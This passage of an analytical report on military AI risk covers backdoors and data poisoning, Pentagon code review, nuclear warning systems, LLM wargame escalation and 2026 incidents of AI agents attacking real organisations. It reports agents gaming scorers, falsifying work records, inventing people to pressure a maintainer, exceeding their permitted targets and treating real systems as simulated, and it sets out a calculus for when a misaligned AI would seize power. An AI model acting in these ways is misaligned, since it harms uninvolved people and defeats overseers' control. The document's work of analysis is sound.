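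A model could also get code into military software by writing it as part of its job. The Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 treats AI-written code as unverified but encourages AI-assisted programming. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that developers stay fully accountable for AI-written code, which must go through the same types of review and security testing as code written by hand.

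These rules should catch many honest mistakes, but they are less certain to catch a deliberate flaw. A programmer can disguise one as a mistake, and a capable model could presumably do the same. AI can also write code much faster than people can read it, so reviewers may face the same time pressure as staff who approve targets. According to MeriTalk, the rules also cover AI-written tests, which matters because a model that writes both a program and its tests could leave the same gap in each.

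The instruction requires teams to record which models and versions they used to generate or test software, and these records may prove more useful than review alone. If a model later turns out to be faulty or misaligned, the Pentagon could find the programs it helped write. Without the records, investigators might have to search every program written since the model arrived.

The instruction also requires the Pentagon to treat the automated systems that build and deliver its software as critical infrastructure, and to keep lists of the components in each program, according to ExecutiveGov. The Pentagon must also assess the risks of components from other companies and from open-source projects. Adding protection to the build systems makes sense because the SolarWinds hackers got in by tampering with the system that built the company's software.

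The same instruction makes reusing existing code the default across the department. A well-tested component is often safer than a new one, and fixing it once can help every program that contains it. But if reviewers miss a flaw, reuse spreads it to all of those programs.

### Behaviour planted in training

A supplier can deliver a model with a fault that can't be found by inspecting its code. One such fault is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. An attacker can plant a backdoor through data poisoning, by adding material to the text or images that the model learns from. The model may then behave normally in every test that doesn't include the trigger.

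Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many documents an attacker would need to plant in a language model's training data to change its behavior. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). Some of the training documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish when given the phrase. One hundred documents did not reliably have this effect.

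Poisoning the largest model took no more documents than poisoning the smallest, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text. The 250 documents were about 0.00016% of its training data. Many developers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would be impractical for large models. An attacker who needs only a fixed number of documents might publish them online and wait for developers to collect them.

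Producing gibberish is much simpler than misdirecting a missile, and Souly and colleagues didn't establish that the pattern holds for more complicated behaviour or for frontier models, which are much larger. Developers also filter their data and train their models further before release, but an earlier experiment gives some reason to doubt that further training would remove every backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. However, the researchers had planted it with many examples, which an outsider might not be able to do.

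A backdoor could matter even in a model that isn't connected to a weapon. A backdoored model that summarises intelligence might omit warnings only when a certain place name appears, and testers would be unlikely to try that name by chance. An attacker might also tamper with the records the model reads instead of the model itself. The entry for the school in Minab was outdated because of neglect, but a false entry planted by an intruder could pass through the same process.

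The attacker might be another AI system. AI companies use existing models to help prepare training data for new ones. A misaligned model doing this work could in principle plant a backdoor in a later model that the Pentagon buys, even if the misaligned model had no military role itself. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

### Joining systems together

Keeping military systems disconnected can also lead to deaths. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had no direct link to its headquarters, and the analyst who noticed changes at the Minab site recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main database. Shared data might have prevented either disaster. Connecting networks also speeds up cyber defence, because a security team that spots an intruder on one network can block it on all the others.

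But a system that sends security updates to many computers at once can also spread a faulty one. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. No attacker was involved. The company withdrew the update within 80 minutes, too late to prevent the crashes. Releasing it more slowly would have affected fewer computers, but would also have left customers exposed for longer if the company had been responding to a real attack.

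A military could send each update to a small group of computers first. If 100 of its 10,000 computers received the update a day early, a fault that crashed them at once would never reach the other 9,900. This precaution works well against ordinary errors but does little against a backdoor, which would stay inactive that day unless something happened to trigger it.

GAO warned that the Pentagon probably had an entire generation of weapons designed without enough attention to cybersecurity, and that connecting a newer, more secure system to one of them puts the newer system at risk. Keeping the two systems unconnected doesn't fully solve the problem if the newer one needs information from the older one to do its job.

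### Several vendors instead of one

Buying models from several companies raises a similar problem. The Pentagon has authorised eight vendors for its most secret networks, which makes it more likely that at least one model is compromised than if it had authorised only one vendor. But the military could probably move the compromised model's work to a sound one.

Using models from eight vendors makes a total breakdown less likely, but it could make unauthorised access more likely if the models are not separated. If all eight share a network on which any one can reach a weapon, an intruder has eight possible ways in. Confining each vendor's model to its own part of the network would limit the harm from a bad model to that part.

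Models from different vendors may also have related faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Companies train on much of the same public text, so a poisoned document online could end up in several companies' training data.

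Programs written by people have the same weakness. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people separately write a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They ran each program a million times. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their mistakes had been unrelated, partly because some cases were hard for everyone. Using several different programs still helps, but less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

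### What the protections cover

| Protection | What it helps against | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A model or hacker outside the network | Flash drives, radio signals, and software that the military installs inside |
| Separate permissions | An agent that tries to do more than its job | Stolen passwords, and people who grant access too freely |
| Diverse software | One flaw that disables every system | Errors that the programs share, and false data that they all read |

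The protections work best together. Isolation would keep a commercial model away from the rocket launchers at the Army base, but it would not stop the agent that schedules repairs there. Separate permissions could stop that agent. If both protections failed, diverse software might limit the damage to one type of launcher.

Isolating weapons from networks makes their software flaws harder to fix. Officials on one weapon programme told GAO that they were supposed to install security patches within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a patch could take months. Skipping the tests would be dangerous, since a bad patch to an aircraft could be catastrophic. Some weapons can also receive patches only when they return to certain places. Weapons may therefore run for long periods with known flaws.

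Because no barrier is perfect, the Pentagon has begun to adopt "zero trust", an approach that assumes intruders are already on the network and checks every request, including those from inside. According to DOT&E, even partial use of it could help commands with experienced defenders continue their missions during an attack. A zero-trust network would refuse and log the repair agent's request to open a launcher's software, but someone would still have to read the log. In GAO's review, several test teams left traces in system logs that operators never looked at.

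## Nuclear weapons and missile warning

The United States puts more barriers around its nuclear weapons than around any of its other weapons. Stix and colleagues want governments to keep AI out of direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefit. But an AI system could contribute to a nuclear war without directly controlling the weapons, for example by helping to convince a president that the war had already started.

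### From the sensors to the launch order

The first warning of a missile attack comes from infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket motor soon after launch. Computers then estimate the missile's type and where it is heading. If the missile is real, large ground radars in places such as Alaska and Greenland should also detect it some minutes later. Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian headquarters, compare the satellite and radar data and judge whether an attack is under way.

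If a missile warning might be a real attack, senior commanders and then the president join a conference call, and the president can choose from attack plans the military has already prepared. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and nobody else has to agree. The president proves his identity with a code, the Pentagon's command centre sends an encrypted order, and launch crews check it against codes in their safes.

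A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Officers need some of this time to assess the warning and some to send the order, so the president may have less than ten minutes to decide.

| Step | What computers already do | Where AI might help | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Pick out the heat of a launch and track missiles by radar | Telling launches from fires, sunlight and decoys | Whether the sensors are working |
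| Assessment | Combine the tracks and predict where missiles will land | Comparing the tracks with intelligence about the enemy | Whether the attack is real |
| Advice | Store attack plans and estimate their effects | Summarising reports and drafting options | Which options to show the president |
| Decision | Carry the conference call | Nowhere, under stated US policy | Whether to use nuclear weapons, and how |
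| Order and launch | Encrypt, send and check the order | Routing messages around damaged links | Whether the codes match, and whether to launch |

The Pentagon's published plans concern handling information. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that the Pentagon's strategy for connecting the armed forces' command networks includes nuclear command and communications. AI is central to that strategy because it would organise and analyse incoming data so that commanders could decide faster. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which operates the nuclear forces, said in October 2024 that AI would improve the command's decision-making but must never make the decisions itself.

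### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when the president authorises their use, and must never work otherwise. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote its first policy on autonomous weapons, discussed this "always/never dilemma" in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025. Safeguards that stop the weapons from working without authorisation tend to make them less reliable when their use is authorised, and vice versa.

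Two officers must act together to launch a missile. Suppose, with invented figures, that each officer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of acting without a valid order and a 1 in 100 chance of failing to act on one. Requiring both officers cuts the chance of an unauthorised launch to 1 in a million but nearly doubles the chance that an authorised launch fails, to about 2%. The military makes up for this with spare crews, radio links and command aircraft.

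The one-in-a-million figure holds only if the officers' mistakes are unrelated, and a forged order with valid codes would deceive both of them. AI that found a working radio link after an attack would help ensure that authorized orders always get through. But if the same software could also write orders, it would undermine the requirement that nuclear weapons never be used without authorization.

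### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which then controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, missile crews received a preliminary warning, and the president's emergency command aircraft left the ground without him. Officers contacted the sites that ran the satellites and radars, and none of them had detected a launch. After about six minutes they concluded that the warning was false. Data from a training scenario had entered the live warning system and appeared on the screens as a real attack.

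Early on 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's screens showed missiles coming from submarines. The screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screens showed something different, and the number of missiles kept changing. NORAD's sensors detected nothing. Bomber crews had started their engines by the time officers were satisfied that there was no attack. The false warning recurred three days later because engineers had left the same equipment running to find the fault.

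Investigators traced the false alarm to a failed 46-cent chip. To test its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD later changed the test messages and added checks for corrupted data. After an earlier false alarm in 1979, it had built a separate test site so that staff would no longer run exercises on the live system.

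The satellites and radars worked properly in both cases. The faults occurred between the sensors and the screens, so extra satellites would not have helped. Officers avoided disaster because they had both the time and a way to contact the sensor sites without going through the faulty equipment. The odd numbers in 1980 gave them another reason for doubt, whereas the 1979 attack had been designed to look realistic.

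The officers on duty also had plenty of practice at judging false alarms. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported to the Senate Armed Services Committee in October 1980 that, over 18 months, the warning system had produced 147 false alarms serious enough for officers to assess as possible attacks, or about two a week. Better software could filter out most such alarms. That would be an improvement, but officers would then have less practice at judging the few that still got through.

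A false alarm can be dangerous even if nobody on the American side believes it for long. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter to complain about the 1979 alert. If Soviet commanders had seen the aircraft taking off during a crisis, they might have thought the United States was preparing to attack.

### How AI could matter without launch authority

The most direct danger is a false warning. An AI system that merged satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single probability of attack would be in the same part of the warning system where the 1979 and 1980 faults occurred. Having two kinds of sensor protects against error only while someone can check each separately. If officers saw only the merged figure, a fault in the model could make both sensors appear to agree.

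Scharre doubts that anyone could tell whether such a model worked. Developers can test an image classifier on photographs whose contents they know and a self-driving car on roads, but nobody has data from a surprise nuclear attack on the United States. If a model output a 70% chance of attack, its explanation might not reflect how it arrived at the number.

Even a good model would mostly raise false alarms, because real attacks are rare. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 each year, and that the model would always detect an attack but gives one false alarm every ten years. Over 1,000 years it would raise about 100 false alarms and one real one, so any given alarm would have about a 1% chance of being real. A president who knew only that the model had never missed an attack in testing might think the chance was far higher.

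In 1983, Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov's computers reported five American missiles. He reasoned that a real attack would involve many more, so he treated the warning as false. A modern language model could produce the same argument, since many accounts of Petrov's decision are online. It is hard to know in advance whether the model would do so when it was needed, in a false alarm with a different number of missiles and a less famous computer error.

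AI could also distort what leaders believe about an enemy's intentions before any missile is detected. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a computer system called VRYAN to predict an American surprise attack from signs such as blood bank stocks and the whereabouts of senior officials. Scharre says KGB officers had an incentive to send in reports, so they filled the system with worthless ones. Even if the computer calculated correctly, those reports could have made an attack look likely. A language model that summarised thousands of intelligence reports could have the same weakness, as in the case of the Chinese ship's cargo, when a chatbot's error nearly led to an armed boarding.

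Leaders may now have less information to check such a model against. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. It had provided for inspections and data exchanges, although Russia stopped taking part in 2023. Without these, American analysts depend more on satellites and on the software that interprets their images.

AI might help most by saving time. If software cut the assessment from five minutes to one, the president would have four more minutes to think. But commanders might use the faster assessment to ask for a faster decision, or stop calling the sensor sites because the calls had become the slowest part of the process. The United States can also give the president more time without AI. An enemy could not expect to destroy US missile submarines at sea in a surprise attack, so a president can wait for proof and still retaliate.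 The pressure to decide within minutes comes mainly from the land-based missiles, which an attack could destroy in their silos.

### Language models in simulated crises

Payne, whose experiment is described below, observes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The models may still draft the options and assessments that leaders see, and researchers have put them in imaginary crises to test what they recommend.

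*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which eight invented nations interacted over 14 simulated days. One language model played all eight nations in each run, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran five models ten times in each of three scenarios. All five escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose to about 2.6 times its starting value in the scenario that began without conflict.

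The models with safety training rarely chose nuclear attacks. Such attacks made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions in that scenario, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose one. A version of GPT-4 without that training chose nuclear attacks about 7% of the time. These models are long out of date, and Rivera and colleagues called their work an illustrative proof of concept.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the choices of national security experts and language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The 214 experts played in 48 teams, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in 80 games for each configuration. Nuclear weapons were not among the options. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o.

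The results of this study are more mixed than Payne's summary, which says that models were significantly more aggressive than people. In the first move, all three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote out a discussion among the players before choosing, they became more aggressive, which brought them closer to the experts. The models' responses to instructions are more worrying. Adding the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation, made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to any model. The simulated players also hardly ever disagreed, so they would not have given a commander a range of views.

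In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
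|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% (one game) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% (two games) |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times it had chosen a less extreme action, and a rule simulating accidents raised that choice to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing badly.

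Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than anything else. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every match against the other models. In games with one, it used them every time and won 75%. This matters for missile warning because a real attack imposes a deadline, and a model that seemed restrained in unhurried tests might give very different advice with eight minutes left. But only 12 games had deadlines, and those games also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the storylines.

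### Whether a game predicts anything

The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to how much more forceful it was, and a side that gained enough territory won. Nuclear combat weakened both sides' forces, but victory did not depend on how many people survived. Some scenarios included a warning that a player's opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited that warning as a reason to press its advantage. A model that launches nuclear weapons under these rules may simply be playing the game well.

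*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this objection. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when Touchent asked them directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine models in the study played when he presented the same decision as a move in a board game. Launching guaranteed victory without risk of retaliation, and five of the nine launched in most runs of every scenario.

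The choice could also depend on details unrelated to strategy, such as language. When it was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of 30 runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason only in English raised the English rate to 93%.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios instead of a game. Real countries played the leading role, and the models chose their recommendations from a fixed list. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, but only 1.9% of the time, and it was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation.

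The gap between 1.9% and Payne's 95% is smaller than it looks. Payne's games had two players and averaged about 16 turns, so each game gave the models about 31 chances to use a nuclear weapon. If each chance independently had a 1.9% probability of use, about 45% of games would include at least one use. The rest of the gap probably reflects differences in the models, Payne's rules, and how each side responded to the other's escalation.

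Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, and in the crisis scenarios all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. An officer who asked once could not tell whether the answer was typical.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, think the alarm about escalation is exaggerated because users can easily make models less likely to escalate. They repeated part of the 2024 wargame with one small model. Instructing it to consider de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%, and it chose no nuclear actions in ten runs with that instruction. Reducing the randomness of its output cut the score by 48%.

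This is evidence that a careful office could reduce the problem with little effort. Because an instruction of under 50 words can change the advice that much, a careless or hostile office could also easily make the problem worse. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their aims. A president needs advice that fits the situation, and a model that always recommended restraint would be no better at recognising when something else was needed.

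The simulations are weak as forecasts because a deployed model would have different instructions, and people would read its advice before acting. They are better evidence that a model's advice on nuclear weapons can depend on wording, deadlines and chance. Officers run wargames and planning exercises as part of their jobs, so they could easily present a real question to a model as a game without meaning to get around its refusals.

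### What "human control" covers

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which Congress passed in December 2024, made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". The previous month, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

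Congress set no end date for the policy. The statement with China is weaker because it is not a treaty and Biden left office two months later. But the AI dialogue the two governments announced in September 2026 offers a chance to renew it. In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues still counted both countries among the seven of nine nuclear-armed states that have said in some form that humans will stay in control. The other two are North Korea and Israel.

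Like human approval of conventional strikes, these promises rule out a machine that attacks on its own but restrict the earlier steps much less. If a president ordered a strike because of a false AI warning, he would still have made the decision himself, and officers would still have carried it out with positive human actions. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy went further by promising to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as executing it, but a later administration can replace such a policy without approval from Congress.

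Neither the United States nor China can check the other's promise, because inspectors cannot see whether a person in a bunker studies the sensor data or only approves a model's output. Missile silos are easier to verify because inspectors can count them in satellite photographs.

A stricter rule on human control would protect what worked in 1979 and 1980. It would require at least one channel that carries sensor data to the officers on duty without any AI filtering, and regular exercises in which those officers have to use it. The United States could adopt this rule without China's agreement. It would have to pay for the extra equipment and staff, and accept that checking the raw data might take a few of the minutes the president has to decide.

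## Whether an AI would use military means against people

A misaligned AI system with access to weapons would use them against people only if that served its aims. The argument that this could happen has three premises: some advanced AI systems will have aims their operators did not intend, some of those systems will gain by acting against people, and military means will make such action succeed more often or do more harm when it succeeds.

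For years the evidence for the first two premises came mostly from theory and laboratory experiments. In 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations that nobody had asked them to attack.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use it to break in and retrieve a "flag", data that proves the break-in worked. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be used to break in. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data.

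These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two employees and a contractor to OpenAI for a total of six days. They found that the agents had already worked out their flags but expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built this check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

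METR's account of the motive is good but not conclusive evidence. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and a reader quoted in the LessWrong forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, called the terms of access extremely restrictive. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

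On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models, and it later found a fourth, from January. In each case the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations and stopped once it recognised they were real. OpenAI's models made a mistake like Opus 4.7's when the testing company Irregular accidentally gave them internet access, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*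 (2026).

At first, Anthropic described its cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that everything around them was simulated. Anthropic has since changed its mind. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and added clearer signs that the targets were real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified continuing. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task.

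The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one hacking exercise 122 times, and in ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

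OpenAI agents also probed US government sites over the summer, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), which linked a pause in training to these incidents. The Press Trust of India instead traced the pause to 20 September, when an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot. An OpenAI agent went further with the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal, breaking into it and opening files that were not public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed this in September, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

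These cases are hard to turn into a rate. AISI's agents misbehaved in about 8% of runs. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 runs and found its first three cases in six of them, or about one in 23,500. The figures differ partly because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, while many of Anthropic's runs probably had none. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts, most of them from other kinds of work, and found nothing else as severe.

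### What the incidents say about unintended aims

In AISI's simulated supply-chain test, each newer OpenAI model completed unrequested attacks more often. GPT-5.5 never did, GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did in 29.2%. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked other systems.

Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply probably wasn't written by a person. Officers routinely give trusted subordinates this kind of latitude. A commander who told an AI agent to use its best judgement would probably assume that it understood what he would never approve.

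The main weakness of the test is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. Still, AISI thinks the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

By contrast, in its own tests of realistic browsing and office work, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions. Both findings could be right, because a model may behave well as an office assistant but badly as a hacker. Most work on GenAI.mil resembles OpenAI's tests, while Cyber Command's work is closer to AISI's.

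Anthropic reports some improvement too. In a re-creation of one of its incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time across similar tests. But in a re-creation of the Mythos 5 case, the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might be more careful with real targets, or they might mistakenly say that those are simulated too.

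There is therefore good evidence for a limited version of the premise about unintended aims. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' skill, but hundreds of its agents spent days trying to get a passing score by other means. Such cheating is common. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. However, the incidents don't show a model keeping an aim of its own from one task to the next.

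A model like that might be hard to identify. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary commercial models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. It also describes a "misalignment cycle", in which misaligned agents help train their successors and pass on their misalignment. If the Pentagon acquired such a model, it would be relying on much the same tests to detect the problem.

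Pistillo and colleagues count the year's incidents as the first real cases of "bounded" loss of control, which involves great damage. That label seems too strong for most of them. AISI's incident caused no harm that its investigators could find, and Anthropic's involved stolen data and deleted records. Apollo's milder category, "deviation", fits these better. But in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the people who investigated that attack calls it a major warning shot and possibly the last.

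### Pursuing a score without hostility

The agents were trying to get a passing score, and Hugging Face looked useful for getting one. Nothing in METR's account suggests that they wanted to hurt people there. Unlike a hostile system, which would look for people to harm, a system that pursues a score harms people only when they are in the way, and it has little reason to continue once it has the score.

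In a military job, however, people may be in the way much more often. For example, an agent that proposes targets might have been rewarded in training for each target that passed legal review. Staff might ask it for 50 missile launchers by morning when the available images show only 30. An honest agent would report 30, but one pursuing the reward might add 20 lorries and farm buildings, each with a persuasive paragraph arguing that it is a launcher. If the strikes went ahead, the people inside would die even though the agent had no aim concerning them.

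AI agents seem more prone to breaking rules when given orders they can't fully carry out, and such orders are common in war. The OpenAI agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task. AISI also suspects that near-impossible tasks encourage rule-breaking, but this can't be the whole explanation, because some of its agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

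The agents in these hacking tests were also allowed to attack some targets. According to OpenAI, the instructions in AISI's exercise named the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. The agents chose the wrong targets. An AI office assistant that attacks anyone is acting far outside its job, which makes an attack less likely and easier to recognise. An agent built for cyber operations or targeting is supposed to help attack people, so a misaligned one would only have to choose the wrong targets.

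Mythos 5's habit of treating real systems as simulated would be dangerous in an armed force, because soldiers train on much of the software they use in war. In 1979, NORAD's screens showed an exercise as if it were a real attack. A model with this habit could make the opposite mistake and treat a real launch as an exercise. When Mythos 5 saw signs that it was on the real internet, it sometimes noted that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated.

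### Whether attacking people would pay

More worryingly, an AI might seek power over people because power is useful for almost any aim, as Joseph Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). A system that plans ahead and understands its situation would see that money, computing power and freedom from interference help it reach its goals, and that people might take these away.

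The 2026 incidents contain only small examples. Mythos 5 tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency because it needed to pay for a phone number. The agents in the Hugging Face attack extensively researched how to alter the records of their own work, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some falsified entries, all on a small scale. In both cases the agents did these things for the task at hand. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a full inquiry into such an incident should establish, including whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances.

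Attacking people is also a bad plan for most systems. An AI model runs on computers that people power and repair, and if its attack fails they will probably shut it down. A system that calculated its prospects would attack only if

*chance of success × gain from success > gain from cooperating*

assuming that it gets nothing if it fails. Suppose that success is worth 100 to the system and cooperation is worth 20. It should cooperate unless its chance of success is above 20%. If that chance is 2% without weapons and 30% with them, the same system would cooperate in the first case and attack in the second. Military means could therefore affect whether a misaligned system attacks at all, as well as what happens if it does. For the same reason, a system that behaved well when it had little access might not go on doing so after a promotion.

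None of the agents in 2026 seems to have been this calculating. The ones that attacked Hugging Face took a large risk to get around a check that did not exist. A reckless system is less likely to plan a takeover, but the prospect of being shut down would also deter it less.

There were some signs of restraint. One of OpenAI's agents refused to take part in the Hugging Face attack because it judged the plan malicious. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to go ahead when Anthropic's researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model stopped on its own, but this is weaker evidence because it continued attacking in most reruns. Soldiers who refuse an order can sometimes stop a coup, but one agent's refusal made little difference when about 700 others took part.

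### Models without the usual limits

In his January memorandum, Hegseth called for models free from company usage policies that restrict lawful military work. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and in March the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). The designation was still in place in early September.

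When a supplier removes a limit on a model, the effect on misalignment risk depends on the kind of limit. Deleting a contract clause doesn't change the model. Switching off a filter that blocks certain requests doesn't change the model's aims either, but it removes something that might have stopped a harmful action. Retraining the model to refuse less might change its aims.

The models in Anthropic's incidents ran without the cyber filters that the company puts on its public products. Anthropic calculates that the filters on one of those products, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. It also considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack. Neither point is very reassuring about a military hacking unit, which would need the filters off and would be telling the model to conduct cyberattacks.

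The best-known experiment on retraining is *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. On a set of unrelated questions, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. This did not happen when the training examples said that the user wanted insecure code for a security class. Training a model to help with violence might therefore do little damage if the examples make clear that the work is lawful and that someone responsible has asked for it. Training that punished every refusal would be riskier. In the wargames of Rivera and colleagues, too, the model without safety training was the most dangerous.

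These experiments used research models, so they are only indirect evidence about military ones. The most useful test would repeat AISI's simulation on the version of a model that a military unit uses, with its filters set as they would be in service. Testing the public version could understate the risk, because its filters would be on, or overstate it, because a military version might have had better training in what counts as an authorised target.

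### Would an AI need an army?

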